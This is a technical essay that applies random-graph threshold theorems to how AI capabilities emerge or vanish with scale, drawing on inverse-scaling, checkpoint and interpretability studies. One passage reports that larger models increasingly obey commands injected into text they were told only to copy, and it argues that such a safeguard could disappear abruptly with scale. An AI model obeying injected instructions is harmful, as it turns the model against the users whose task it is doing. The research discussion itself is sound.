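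## Monotonicity: capabilities that scale can remove

Independent skills would not be enough, because the threshold theorems also need monotonicity. People often defend that assumption by saying that bigger models can do more, which runs together three different claims:

- Links never hurt: a network that has the capability would still have it after learning one more link.
- Links accumulate: a larger training run learns every link that a smaller one learns.
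- Success rises: the share of seeds that acquire the capability never falls as scale increases.

A link here means whatever an application counts as a component. If adding a link never removes the capability, and larger networks keep the links that smaller ones have, then success rises with scale because every network that had the capability keeps it. Rising success doesn't imply either condition, though. It can also occur when larger networks lose links and some of the links they gain do harm, as long as more networks gain the capability than lose it.

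### Where the proof uses monotonicity

Perkins's short proof of the Bollobás–Thomason theorem takes the union of independent copies of a random graph. It relies on the fact that adding an edge never destroys the property and that the union keeps every edge from every copy. Suppose the property has probability 0.1 in G(n,p).

1. At least one of k copies has the property with probability 1 − 0.9^k, which is 0.65 for ten copies and 0.95 for 29.
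2. The union contains all the edges of every copy, so if any copy has the property and extra edges can't destroy it, the union has it too.
3. Any given edge is in the union with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is at most kp. With p = 0.001 and ten copies it is 0.00996, just short of 0.01. The union is therefore a slightly thinned G(n,kp), and adding the missing edges can't destroy the property either.

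So the property has probability at least 0.65 at 10p and at least 0.95 at 29p. Accumulation holds by construction here, because a union contains its parts.

Neural networks have no obvious counterpart to the union. A model trained on the merged data of ten smaller models does not contain those models, and its single training run may reach a solution that none of theirs would have found. In the peeling model of Liao and colleagues, the merged data would serve as the union because extra texts never reduce what the learner has learned, but that follows from the learning rule they chose.

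Width looks more promising. A sufficiently wide network can represent whatever ten small networks can, because it could hold them side by side with every connection between them set to zero. But training may not find that arrangement. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, some wider networks succeeded less often than narrower ones on the counting task.

One construction that does work is to train ten networks with different seeds, keep them all, and use the test for the capability to pick one that passes. If each network has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 65%, for ten times the compute. But the theorem does not guarantee even a coarse threshold when a laboratory instead uses ten times the compute to train one larger model.

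### Tasks on which larger models did worse

The best-known evidence that success does not always rise with scale comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, *Inverse Scaling*, 2023). Entrants had to submit at least 300 examples per task. The organisers tested the submissions on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, trained with between 10^18 and 10^23 operations. Some of these models were private, so entrants could not tune their examples to them. Of 99 submissions, 11 won prizes, and human workers agreed with the answer keys of the winning tasks at least 98% of the time.

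Many of the tasks are easy for people. In Memo Trap, the model must write a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy", but larger models were more likely to write "fonder". In Redefine, the prompt defines π as 462 and the model must give the first digit of π. In Modus Tollens, the model must decide whether "if John has a pet, then John has a dog" and "John doesn't have a dog" together imply that John has no pet. In Hindsight Neglect, the model judges whether a bet was wise after seeing examples in which every wise bet happened to win. In Prompt Injection, the model must repeat or capitalise sentences while ignoring any commands inside them.

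Soon after the contest, *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested the winning tasks on PaLM, a Google model family. The largest PaLM model had 540 billion parameters and used about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Performance still got steadily worse with size on only four of the 11 tasks. On six it followed a U shape, falling and then recovering, and on one it improved throughout. The table also includes results that McKenzie and colleagues report for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

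| Task | Smallest models | Largest models in the contest | PaLM and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redefine | Above chance | Often at or below chance | PaLM kept declining |
| Modus Tollens | Near 100% | Near 0% | PaLM partly recovered; GPT-4 near 100% |
| Hindsight Neglect | At chance | Mostly below chance | PaLM recovered strongly; GPT-4 at 100% |
| Prompt Injection | Failed | Improved up to about 10^21 operations, then got worse | PaLM kept declining |

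GPT-4 still did worse on Memo Trap than any GPT-3 model. On several of the tasks where PaLM's performance was U-shaped, the largest model was no better than the smallest, so a U-shape doesn't mean a task is solved.

Not all of these tasks show scale removing a capability. In Hindsight Neglect, the small models were guessing, so they had no capability to lose. Modus Tollens is doubtful because the correct answer to every example is "yes", so a small model that always answers "yes" scores 100% without any logic. Redefine and Prompt Injection are better examples because performance on them started above chance or improved before it declined.

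The results come from one model per size, so they show how scores change with size, not how success rates change. Still, most winning tasks showed the same trend in most of the model families, so unlucky seeds are an unlikely explanation. The results are therefore evidence against the success rate rising with model size.

The proposed explanations also count against the claim that links never hurt. A model that has never learned the proverb can't fail Memo Trap by reciting it. McKenzie and colleagues attribute the decline on Prompt Injection to larger models getting better at following instructions, including the injected ones. Wei and colleagues suggest that a U-shape occurs when a task contains an easier "distractor task", which medium-sized models learn to do instead of the real task and large models learn to ignore. They call this hypothesis speculative and did not test it directly.

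How much of the capability disappears with scale depends on the prompt. When Wei and colleagues put one solved example before each question, performance on the four tasks that had still been declining with scale became U-shaped or flat. When the example also included step-by-step reasoning, PaLM models of every size were nearly perfect on Modus Tollens. So the models could do the logic, and size changed how they responded to the question without an example. The property in a threshold theorem therefore has to include the prompt, because the same model can have a capability under one prompt and lack it under another, and the capability may be monotone in scale under only one of them.

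### Capabilities that fade during training

Comparing different models doesn't show whether the larger one lost a link or never learned it. Comparing checkpoints, which are copies of one network saved during training, avoids that problem. If a network only gained links during training, and those links never hurt a capability, then no capability could disappear from one checkpoint to the next.

McKenzie and colleagues tested 15 checkpoints of each of several Anthropic models, trained on up to 400 billion tokens. On Pattern Match Suppression, where the model has to break a repeating pattern on request, accuracy dropped sharply at around a billion tokens in all but the smallest model, where it dropped later. On Resisting Correction, where the model has to repeat a sentence without fixing its errors, the largest model's score switched between rising and falling several times in a single training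 run. At least one of the two claims is therefore false for these tasks, though we can't determine which from the scores alone.

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a more fundamental capability under controlled conditions. This is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the input without any change to the parameters. The networks saw eight labelled images, mostly of handwritten characters, and had to label a ninth. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so a network could find a match and copy its label. But each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could memorise the labels instead.

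Singh and colleagues tested for copying by giving characters random new labels, so that memorised labels were no help and guessing would score 50%. Accuracy on this test rose well above chance and then declined, while the training loss kept falling and memorisation slowly improved. An earlier study with the same settings had seen no decline, but it stopped at 500,000 training steps, whereas Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for up to 50 million.

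The decline occurred at every depth tested, and also when word representations from the LLaMA language models replaced the images. It was slower with more characters, and with a moderately skewed distribution in which a few characters are common and most are rare, like words in ordinary text. Large language models may therefore be far from the point where this decline would occur, if it occurs in them at all. Each setting was run with two seeds, which behaved alike.

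The loss of in-context learning is the clearest evidence against accumulation, but it can be read another way. Singh and colleagues present preliminary evidence that the mechanisms for copying and memorising compete. If memorisation gradually destroys the copying mechanism, links fail to accumulate. But if the copying mechanism survives and memorisation only overrides it, links have accumulated and one of them hurts in-context learning. Either way, the loss isn't inevitable. A penalty on large parameters seemed to prevent it, and *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that in-context learning persists when the labelled examples include an exact match for the query.

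### More pre-training, worse fine-tuning

Developers usually train a language model on a very large body of general text (pre-training) and then on a smaller set of examples of the desired behaviour (fine-tuning). In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens was about 3% worse at following instructions, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions, than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion. Before fine-tuning, the model had improved with further pre-training on every task they measured. They chose the best learning rate for each checkpoint separately, so a badly chosen learning rate does not explain the drop.

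They attribute this to growing fragility. In a second experiment, they trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to the trained parameters. The same noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. The extra knowledge from longer training outweighed the extra damage only up to a point, which came earlier with more noise or a higher learning rate in fine-tuning.

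So links can accumulate throughout pre-training and success can still fall once the developer fine-tunes the model. This contradicts only the claim that success rises, and only for the two stages taken together. The drop is also only a few percentage points, which will rarely turn a pass into a fail unless the model was already close to the pass mark.

Springer and colleagues did not find the effect in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, and the decline in OLMo-1B began at roughly 2,500, so the result doesn't show that larger models avoid the effect.

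### Longer reasoning and stricter tests

A model can also get worse when it uses more computation to answer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, on tasks designed to expose such failures. Accuracy fell on some of these tasks as the reasoning got longer. It did not fall on standard arithmetic benchmarks, and the old Inverse Scaling Prize tasks showed very little of the effect.

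This result does not affect the claims about links, since the parameters are the same however long the model reasons. It shows success falling with scale only if scale includes the compute spent on answering. But it conflicts with the inference model of Ellis-Mohr and colleagues, in which a larger budget of steps can only help.

Whether longer reasoning helps or hurts also depends on the training method. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), an audio model's accuracy fell sharply when it had to reason at length without suitable training. After training that rewarded good reasoning steps, accuracy rose with reasoning length to a peak of 77.1% at about 35 to 40 tokens.

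In a newer case, whether success rises with network depth may depend on the pass mark the experimenter picks. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* includes a grammar task in which networks turn statements into questions. On the sentences that distinguish the two grammatical rules, most three-layer networks scored around 70%, while most six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored zero. The share of networks that pass therefore rises with depth if the pass mark is 95%, but may well fall if it is 50%, because nearly all the three-layer networks would pass and some of the six-layer ones would not.

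### Properties with two thresholds

A property that isn't monotone may not have a threshold. For example, the property of having an odd number of edges has no threshold window. Once a random graph has a few edges on average, the probability that the number is odd is close to 50%, and it stays there until almost every possible edge is present.

Many non-monotone properties are better behaved because they combine monotone ones, as "has an edge but no triangle" does. Edges appear when p is near 1/n² and triangles when p is near 1/n, so the property appears near the lower value and disappears near the higher one, with a coarse threshold at each. In a graph on 1,000 points, its probability reaches 95% at an average of about 3 edges, falls back to 95% at about 340, and drops to 5% at 1,310.

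The upper threshold can also be sharp. The property "has an edge but is not connected" appears at the threshold for having an edge and vanishes at the sharp threshold for connectivity. The theorems apply separately to having an edge and to being connected, so they allow a property to disappear, as well as appear, over a narrow range.

Prompt Injection has a similar form. To succeed, a model must carry out the original instruction and not act on the injected one. If following the original instruction has one threshold and following the injected one has another at a larger scale, performance should rise and then fall with scale, as it did. The score curves don't show whether either threshold is sharp. But if threshold theorems support the claim that a dangerous capability could appear suddenly, they also support the claim that a safeguard such as ignoring injected commands could vanish just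 as suddenly.

### Almost monotone properties

A property can still satisfy a threshold theorem if adding components only occasionally destroys it. *Hypergraph Removal Lemmas via Robust Sharp Threshold Theorems* (Lifshitz, 2018) proves a version of the Friedgut–Kalai theorem for such properties, called almost monotone. The definition compares two random sets. The smaller set includes each component with probability q, and the larger set adds more at random so that each is included with probability p. A property is almost monotone if the probability that the smaller set has it and the larger set does not is less than δ.

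Lifshitz also replaces symmetry with the weaker condition that fixing the states of any few components barely changes the property's probability. The result applies to any q < p that are more than ε apart and at least ε away from 0 and 1, where ε is any small margin. If the share of pairs that violate monotonicity is below some tolerance δ, the property's probability is either below ε at q or above 1 − ε at p, so it can't stay at middling values over a wide range of p. Because δ depends on ε and not on the number of components, a large system can have many violations as long as they remain a small share of the pairs.

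The definition implies that an almost monotone property can lose at most δ of its probability between q and p. If success falls by 20 percentage points as components are added, the tolerance δ must be at least 0.2. The theorem does not apply to a capability that nearly all small networks have and nearly all large ones lack.

Lifshitz's theorem requires q and p to stay away from 0, so it doesn't cover sparse graphs, such as one with a million skills and a few links per skill, where p is a few millionths. It also relaxes only the assumption that adding links never hurts. The larger set of links in each pair must still contain the smaller one, so links still have to accumulate. Lifshitz adds that the original theorem gives better quantitative bounds, so his version helps little in estimating how wide a window would be in practice.

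### Most capabilities do improve

In ordinary experience, though, larger models are better at most things. The contest organisers had to search for exceptions, and they awarded none of the larger prizes because no task met the criteria. Several of the declines later reversed in larger models. Because entrants were searching for failures, the 11 winning tasks show that such failures exist but provide little evidence of how common they are. For a capability picked at random, it is a reasonable working assumption that success rises with scale, at least between models that differ a lot in scale.

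Measuring a threshold window also requires only that success rises. If the success rate climbs steadily from 5% to 95%, the width of that climb is a property of those training runs, regardless of how the links behave.

A success rate that rises with network size isn't enough to apply the theorems, because it doesn't show that larger networks keep the capabilities of smaller ones. Suppose 60% of small networks and 80% of large ones acquire a capability, and each small network is paired with a large one. If each large network contained its paired small one and added links never removed the capability, the small network would never succeed where the large one failed. If the outcomes were independent, this would happen in 12% of pairs (0.6 × 0.2). The success rates are the same in both cases, so they can't show which one holds. Using the same seed number for two networks of different sizes doesn't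 make them a matched pair.

Two checkpoints from the same training run are the closest available match for a comparison. Counting how often the earlier one passes a test that the later one fails, across many seeds and capabilities, would directly estimate the share of violations. This would not distinguish lost links from harmful ones, but if the share were close to zero, both claims would be much better supported for training length. Training length is only one way to increase scale.

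## Symmetry: capabilities that depend on a few components

A capability that is never lost as scale increases can still have a wide threshold window, because the Friedgut–Kalai theorem also assumes symmetry. Without symmetry, a single component can determine the outcome, however many others there are. Trained networks could lie anywhere between that extreme and one where thousands of components have equal influence.

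### Influence and slope

By the Margulis–Russo lemma, the slope of the probability curve is the sum of the influences. In *Threshold Phenomena and Influences*, Kalai and Safra give the range of that sum for monotone properties that have a 50% probability at p = 0.5. The sum is at least 1, equals 1 only when a single component determines the outcome, and is largest for a simple majority. In a majority of 1,001 components, each one affects the outcome only when the other 1,000 split evenly, which happens 2.5% of the time, so the sum is about 25.

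Symmetry rules out the bottom of this range, because equal influences must add up to at least the order of log n. This minimum can still be far below the majority's total. Michael Ben-Or and Nathan Linial invented a property called "tribes", which divides the components into groups and holds if at least one group is entirely on. With 177 groups of eight, every component has the same influence, but the total is 5.6 and the window runs from 0.36 to 0.60. A majority of about as many components has a window from 0.478 to 0.522.

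The table compares three properties whose components are independent and each on with probability p.

| Property | Threshold window | Largest influence at p = 0.5 | Slope at p = 0.5 | Slope at p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 1,001 components | 0.474 to 0.526 | 0.025 | 25 | 0 |
| One deciding component | 0.05 to 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority and one required component | 0.480 to 0.95 | 0.5 | 13 | 1 |

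The last property holds when most of the 1,001 components are on and one further component is on too. Its probability climbs from 5% at p = 0.480 to 50% at p = 0.526. After that, most of the 1,001 components are practically certain to be on, so the probability practically equals p and reaches 95% only at p = 0.95. Someone who stopped measuring at p = 0.53 would see a steep rise and might expect it to continue.

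Lifshitz describes a variant in which the special component isn't required but reduces how many other components are needed. If 30% of the others suffice when it is on, but 70% are needed when it is off, the probability jumps to about 0.3 at p = 0.3, rises linearly with p to about 0.7, and then jumps to about 1 at p = 0.7.

### The junta theorem

A junta is a property that depends only on a small fixed set of components, and it always has a coarse threshold. Friedgut (1998) proved a converse in *Boolean Functions With Low Average Sensitivity Depend On Few Coordinates*, where "average sensitivity" is another name for total influence. If a property's total influence is at most I, then some junta agrees with it in all but a fraction ε of cases. The junta's size depends on I, ε and how close p is to 0 or 1, but not on the total number of components.

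If the probability rises from 5% to 95% over a window of width W in p, its average slope there is 0.9/W, so the total influence must be at most 0.9/W somewhere in the window. For W = 0.3 that is at most 3, however many components there are. So if a window stays wide as the system grows, the property is close to a junta at some p inside it. For example, at p = 0.7, "majority and one required component" almost always agrees with "the required component is on".

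Like Hatami's theorem, though, this one gives a bound too large to be useful for a real network. The junta may have as many as 2^(cI/ε) members, where c is a constant, which is about 10^18 even for c = 1, I = 3 and ε = 0.05. A wide window in one real network therefore does not prove that the capability depends on only a few components. *Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions* (2009) gives a much smaller bound for weighted votes, where the property holds if the total weight of the components that are on passes a cutoff. The junta's size then grows only as I² times a polynomial in 1/ε, but nobody knows whether capabilities behave like weighted votes.

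### A repetition task in fifty language models

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, searched trained networks for the components that determine whether a model can do a task. They used Pythia, a suite of open language models with 154 saved checkpoints per training run. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each. In their main task, the model reads a string, then the same string without its last token, and passes if it predicts the missing token as the most likely next one.

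All ten seeds passed by the end of training at 160 million and 410 million parameters. At the smaller sizes, only some seeds passed. Ten out of ten would still happen 5% of the time if the true pass rate were 74%, so this result does not locate the top of the window. The test also used a single string. When Baherwani and colleagues compared several strings, they kept only seeds that could copy all of them, which left seven at 410 million parameters. If the true pass rate on that stricter test were 95%, seven or fewer of ten seeds would pass about 1% of the time. The window for copying strings in general therefore probably extends beyond 410 million parameters.

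The capability appeared at different times in different seeds, and larger models acquired it earlier on average. In a given run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints, which are 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) apart in a run of 143,000 steps. Since this probability is a continuous measure, a strict scoring rule can't have created the jump.

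To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that passed with the one just before it. An attention head computes a pattern of weights that determines which earlier tokens it draws on. They copied one head's pattern from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, measured how much the probability of the correct token rose, and repeated this for every head. They left out heads that were only learning to put more weight on the first token, which is common and has no obvious use in the task. The 410-million-parameter model has 384 heads, and copying the patterns of the 16 most effective ones together recovered most of the gain, so the capability appeared one checkpoint early.

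Copying needed at least one head that attends to the previous token and another that finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Three other tasks gave similar results: completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

This is good evidence that a capability can depend on a few parts, but these are the last parts to arrive. The rest of the network was already in place at the earlier checkpoint, and it may include thousands of parts that the task also needs. Even copying doesn't depend on one fixed set of 16 heads, since the set varied with the string. On average, 23% of the heads on two strings' combined lists appeared on both lists, compared with 5% by chance, and this share ranged from 7% to 46% across the seven seeds.

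In one artificial task, the parts that determine the result are known exactly. A one-layer transformer with eight heads received 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more, each recording whether the sum of three particular input bits was odd or even. The network had to learn which three. The loss fell in steps, one for each output bit it learned to produce, and the order and timing of the steps varied between seeds. At the step that Baherwani and colleagues examined closely, two heads settled on the right bits at the same time.

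Biasing every head towards the right bits from the start let the network learn the task almost at once, so the search for the pattern was the bottleneck. A longer input makes that search harder. Networks learned every version of the task with eight input bits, but with 32 they almost always failed to learn it within 10,000 steps unless each output bit depended on one input bit or on all of them.

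### Sudden in each run, gradual across scale

Adding heads made learning on this task more successful, and Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for the pattern independently. Their hypothesis has a consequence for the success-rate curve that they do not work out. Suppose a network finds a pattern by chance, at a constant rate during training, and larger networks search faster. Let a be the average number of times that a network of a given size would find the pattern by the end of training. The chance of finding it at least once is 1 − e^(−a), and if a capability needs k different patterns, found independently, the chance of having them all is

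(1 − e^(−a))^k.

| Patterns needed (k) | a at 5% success | a at 95% success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.051 | 3.00 | 58 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 3.68 | 14.5 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 5.74 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.81 | 9.88 | 1.70 |

When a run has to find only one pattern, every successful run changes abruptly when it finds the pattern, but the search rate must rise 58-fold to raise the success rate from 5% to 95%. The Pythia models' sizes span a 29-fold range, so they would not cover that whole increase if the search rate were proportional to the number of parameters. An abrupt change during training is therefore not evidence of a sharp threshold in scale. When a run has to find a thousand patterns, the ratio between the search rates for 95% and 5% success is the same as for connectivity among 1,000 points, because both require a thousand separate things to each happen at least once.

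The table assumes independent searches, but the patterns that copying needs may well help one another form. It also doesn't show how the search rate depends on parameters, which nobody has measured.

### Induction heads and rare skills

Nelson Elhage and colleagues had earlier described these copying heads, known as induction heads, which complete repeated sequences. If token B followed token A earlier in a text, the heads predict B when A appears again. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic linked induction heads to a sharp improvement in in-context learning within a training run. The Pythia results also show how much the timing differs between runs.

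Some patterns in ordinary text help a model predict the next token more than others. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) hypothesizes that induction heads need repeated pairs of tokens, and distinguishes two features of a text. Frequency is how often a token has already appeared. Reliability is how often such a repeat is followed by the same token as before. If four tokens in a passage are repeats and two of them are followed by the same token as last time, the reliability is 50%.

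Unequal frequencies break the symmetry between skills, but their effect on the window depends on how the frequencies are distributed. For example, suppose a capability needs 100 skills, and a network learns each one the first time it trains on a suitable text. If all the skills are equally common, the amount of text must grow 2.15-fold to raise the success rate from 5% to 95%. If one skill is a tenth as common as each of the others, the amount must grow 7.5-fold, because the network usually learns that skill last. But if frequencies fall off gradually, so that the hundredth skill is a hundredth as common as the first, the factor is only about 2.5, because many of the rarest skills are about equally rare. The quantization model also gives skills unequal frequencies, so whether it implies a wide window for a capability depends on how many of the rarest skills that capability needs.

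### Switching parts off

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, switched off attention heads in trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Switching off five heads chosen for a task such as mathematics reduced performance on that task by up to 60% and left unrelated tasks largely intact. Keeping only a task's own heads also gave poor results, so those heads are necessary but not sufficient, much like the required component alongside a majority. Capabilities tended to be more localised in larger models. This is the opposite of what a sharp threshold needs, because the window vanishes only if the largest influence shrinks as networks grow.

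*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extreme results. The researchers searched for neurons (here, single rows or columns of a network's parameter matrices) that were highly active on four very different prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct they found 90, out of about 1.2 million. Switching these off reduced the model's scores on four benchmarks to zero, including MMLU, where it had scored 71%. Switching off 90 random neurons left the MMLU score at 71%. Guessing on a multiple-choice test would score far above zero, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. The experiment therefore shows a general breakdown more than the loss of any particular capability.

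A neuron like that has enormous influence, but it need not widen the success-rate curve. If components are independent and component k is on with its own probability p_k, the slope of the curve with respect to scale s is

Σ (influence of k) × (dp_k/ds).

A part that every network forms at every size in question has p_k close to 1 and adds nothing to the slope. Ji and colleagues found such neurons in every model family they tested, so training may almost always produce them. To matter for the window, a part must be influential and present in some runs but absent in others, like Pythia's copying heads at the smaller sizes.

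Removing parts one at a time can also understate how much they matter. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), removing any one, two or three of four neurons did only mild damage, but removing all four raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by up to five or six orders of magnitude. In the simplest reading, the network works as long as at least one of the four neurons is on. That property is a junta with a window from p = 0.013 to p = 0.53, even though each neuron seems irrelevant while the other three are on.

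### Thousands of comparable parts

Most of these experiments concern narrow tasks, and broader capabilities may depend more evenly on many components. Suppose an exam has 14,000 questions, about the length of MMLU, where each question depends on a separate fact and the pass mark is 70%. If a network knows each fact independently with probability p, its chance of passing rises from 5% to 95% as p increases from 0.694 to 0.706, and no single fact has an influence above 1%. Knowledge of medicine or law might be like this. Kalai and Safra's rule of thumb is to expect a sharp threshold unless there is a good reason not to, and Perkins agrees.

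At least one feature of trained networks could keep the threshold window wide. Bair and colleagues also found "universal heads", whose removal damages many capabilities at once. If some runs at a given size lack a part that the whole exam depends on, the exam works like a vote in which one component is required, and the other 14,000 parts cannot make the threshold window narrow.

Measuring each component's Shapley–Shubik index would settle which case applies. The index is the component's influence averaged over all values of p from 0 to 1, and political scientists use it to measure a voter's power. The indices add up to 1. In the majority of 1,001, each component has an index of about 0.001. If a single component decides the outcome, its index is 1. If the capability needs a majority and one particular component, that component has an index of 0.5 and the others share the rest. Kalai and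 Safra state that the window's absolute width in p tends to zero exactly when the largest index does.

A component's index is also the chance that it brings the property about when components are switched on in random order. An experimenter could estimate it by repeatedly switching off all the attention heads in a network, restoring them in random order, and recording which one brings the capability back. If the most frequent head still accounted for 10% of the trials in ever larger networks, the window could not shrink to zero.

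Bair and colleagues already have much of what is needed to measure the heads' influences. In one version of their method, they switch off each head independently at random, as the theorems assume, and estimate the heads' effects from the resulting scores. However, the estimation assumes that only a few heads matter and pushes small effects towards zero, so it would miss a thousand small influences if they existed.

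Switching off a head in a trained network is different from never forming it, because a network that trained without that head might have used another. Studying the success-rate curve would require training networks from many seeds at each size and recording which patterns each network formed and whether it passed. Imposing the missing pattern on networks that failed, and removing it from networks that passed, would then show whether the pattern decides the outcome or only tends to accompany success.

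## Infinite limits: how wide a threshold is in a finite model

Sharpness is a property of a sequence of ever larger systems, not of any single system. A majority vote of 1,001 components has a window from 0.474 to 0.526, and calling that threshold sharp describes how the window changes in votes of 10,001 components, 100,001 and so on. Physicists use "phase transition" in the same way, and Perkins notes that, strictly, only an infinite system has one.

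Every trained network is finite. To apply the theorems to it, we have to specify which sequence of networks it belongs to, and then calculate how wide the threshold window is at its position in that sequence.

### What is supposed to grow

Suppose a laboratory trains a family of models with 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, gives them all the same test, and plots success rate against parameter count. More seeds and more intermediate sizes would make the curve more exact, but the laboratory would still have only one curve with one window. The experiment has no variable corresponding to n, so testing whether the threshold is sharp would require further curves from larger versions of the same problem.

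The number of parameters could serve as n if something else, such as the amount of training data, served as the input. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, object that changing the width, depth or parameter count switches between kinds of model and does not enlarge one fixed family of tasks. A larger network also does not necessarily make the capability depend on more components, and the lower bound on threshold width that Friedgut and colleagues proved for properties with small minimal sufficient sets holds at any system size. If copying a string never needs more than 16 attention patterns, p has to rise at least 1.2-fold to lift the success rate from 5% to 95%, whether the network has 400 heads or 4 million. For that increase in p to be below 10%, some minimal sufficient set must have at least 31 members, and for it to be below 1%, at least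 296.

The number of skills fits the theorems better, but nobody knows how to count skills. If ten times the compute produced ten times as many links and also brought ten times as many skills within reach, the mean degree would stay the same and the model would never cross a percolation threshold. In Nayak and Varshney's numerical example, by contrast, every level has 1,000 skills at every model size, so adding parameters raises the link probability without enlarging the graph. Their equation for the giant component becomes exact only as the number of skills goes to infinity, and their models never approach that limit.

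The remaining option is to let the size of the task grow, as when the numbers to be added get longer and longer. Bi and colleagues enlarge an arithmetic task in a similar way. But it is hard to say what sequence of larger and larger tasks would correspond to summarising a contract.

### The general bound in a sparse graph

Even without the sequence, we can calculate what the theorems guarantee at a given size. The Friedgut–Kalai theorem bounds the threshold's width by a constant times 1/log n. In a skill graph with 1,000 points, n is the number of possible links, 499,500, so 1/log n is 0.076. Rossignol showed that for a window from 5% to 95%, the constant can be lowered to about 2.94 when n is very large, which would make the bound 0.22. At this n, his explicit formula still includes a sizeable correction, which raises the bound to 0.61.

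The giant component appears at p = 0.001. A guarantee that its window is at most 0.61 wide, or even 0.22, is uninformative because both widths are hundreds of times larger than 0.001. Larger graphs don't help, because the bound falls far more slowly than the threshold's location. With a million points, the threshold is at p = 0.000001, while the bound with the best constant is 0.11. Even for a threshold near p = 0.5, the bound with the best constant does not guarantee a window 0.01 wide until n reaches about 10^128.

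Friedgut and Kalai knew of this weakness and gave a refined bound in the same paper. For small p, the window is at most a constant times

p · log(1/p)/log n.

Dividing by p gives the relative width, log(1/p)/log n. If p falls more slowly than any power of 1/n, this ratio tends to zero and the refined theorem proves a sharp threshold. If p is a power of 1/n, the ratio tends to a positive constant. At the giant component's threshold, the ratio is 0.53 for a thousand points and 0.51 for a million, and it never falls below a half.

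With Rossignol's constant, this means that in a very large graph with N points, a monotone property whose threshold lies near p = 1/N needs at most a 19-fold increase in p for its probability to rise from 5% to 95%. A property decided by one component needs the same increase, so for sparse graphs the symmetric theorem doesn't guarantee a narrower threshold relative to p.

Friedgut and Kalai give examples, built like the "tribes" property, that attain the refined bound up to a constant even when p depends on n, so the bound cannot be improved in general by more than a constant factor. They also remark that their theorem does not imply Erdős and Rényi's result on connectivity. Friedgut's later criterion settles connectivity but not the giant component. The giant component requires a direct calculation because its threshold, 1/N, is a rational power of the number of points.

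### The giant component at 1,000 skills

Béla Bollobás in 1984 and Tomasz Łuczak in 1990 worked out how the giant component emerges in a random graph of N points. As the mean degree rises through this transition, the largest component goes from being similar in size to many others to being much larger than the rest. The transition happens while the mean degree differs from 1 by at most a few multiples of N^(−1/3). With 1,000 points, N^(−1/3) is 0.1, so the transition covers mean degrees within a few tenths of 1.

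This describes the onset, which is not yet a capability. For a capability, take the benchmark from the discussion of skill graphs, with a great many tasks that each need five random skills and a pass mark of 50%. Nearly every large graph passes once the mean degree exceeds 2.35, where the giant component holds a share γ = 0.87 of the skills. In a finite graph this share varies from one random draw to the next, approximately as a normal distribution. The resulting window, measured in mean degree, is about

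3.29/√(Nγ(1 − γ)).

| Points | Friedgut–Kalai bound on p, best constant | Giant component appears at p | Relative width of its onset | Relative width of the benchmark's window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 0.001 | about 10% | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.11 | 0.000001 | about 1% | 0.4% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.07 | 0.000000001 | about 0.1% | 0.01% |

The true windows are narrow, but not because of the theorem that people usually cite. With 1,000 skills, the benchmark's window runs from a mean degree of about 2.19 to 2.50, which an experiment could resolve. With a billion skills, the transition would be practically a step.

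Nayak and Varshney's example is at the top of the table. They present finite-size analysis as their main advance over earlier skill-graph models, and they use it to model how concepts are learned from texts. But for the skill graph, they use the equation for γ that holds only in an infinite graph. At a mean degree of 1, this equation puts no skills in the giant component, but the largest cluster in a graph of 1,000 skills would contain on the order of 100.

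That error is negligible for a five-skill task, since a cluster holding a tenth of the skills contains all five about once in 100,000 attempts. The variation between graphs matters more, because the levels build on one another. At a mean degree of 2.35 and with 1,000 skills, γ has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. The formula multiplies the link probability at level 64 by the twelfth power of γ from the level below, and that power varies by about a fifth between graphs. With a million skills, it would vary by less than 1%. A simulation with 1,000 skills per level could therefore produce a noticeably wider success-rate curve than the formula gives, especially after dozens of levels.

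### From links to compute and years

These widths are all measured in p or mean degree, which no laboratory controls. If p grows as compute to the power a, a window that spans a factor of F in p spans a factor of F^(1/a) in compute. The earlier figure for connectivity among a million skills, a window spanning a factor of about 16 in compute, was calculated with a = 0.1.

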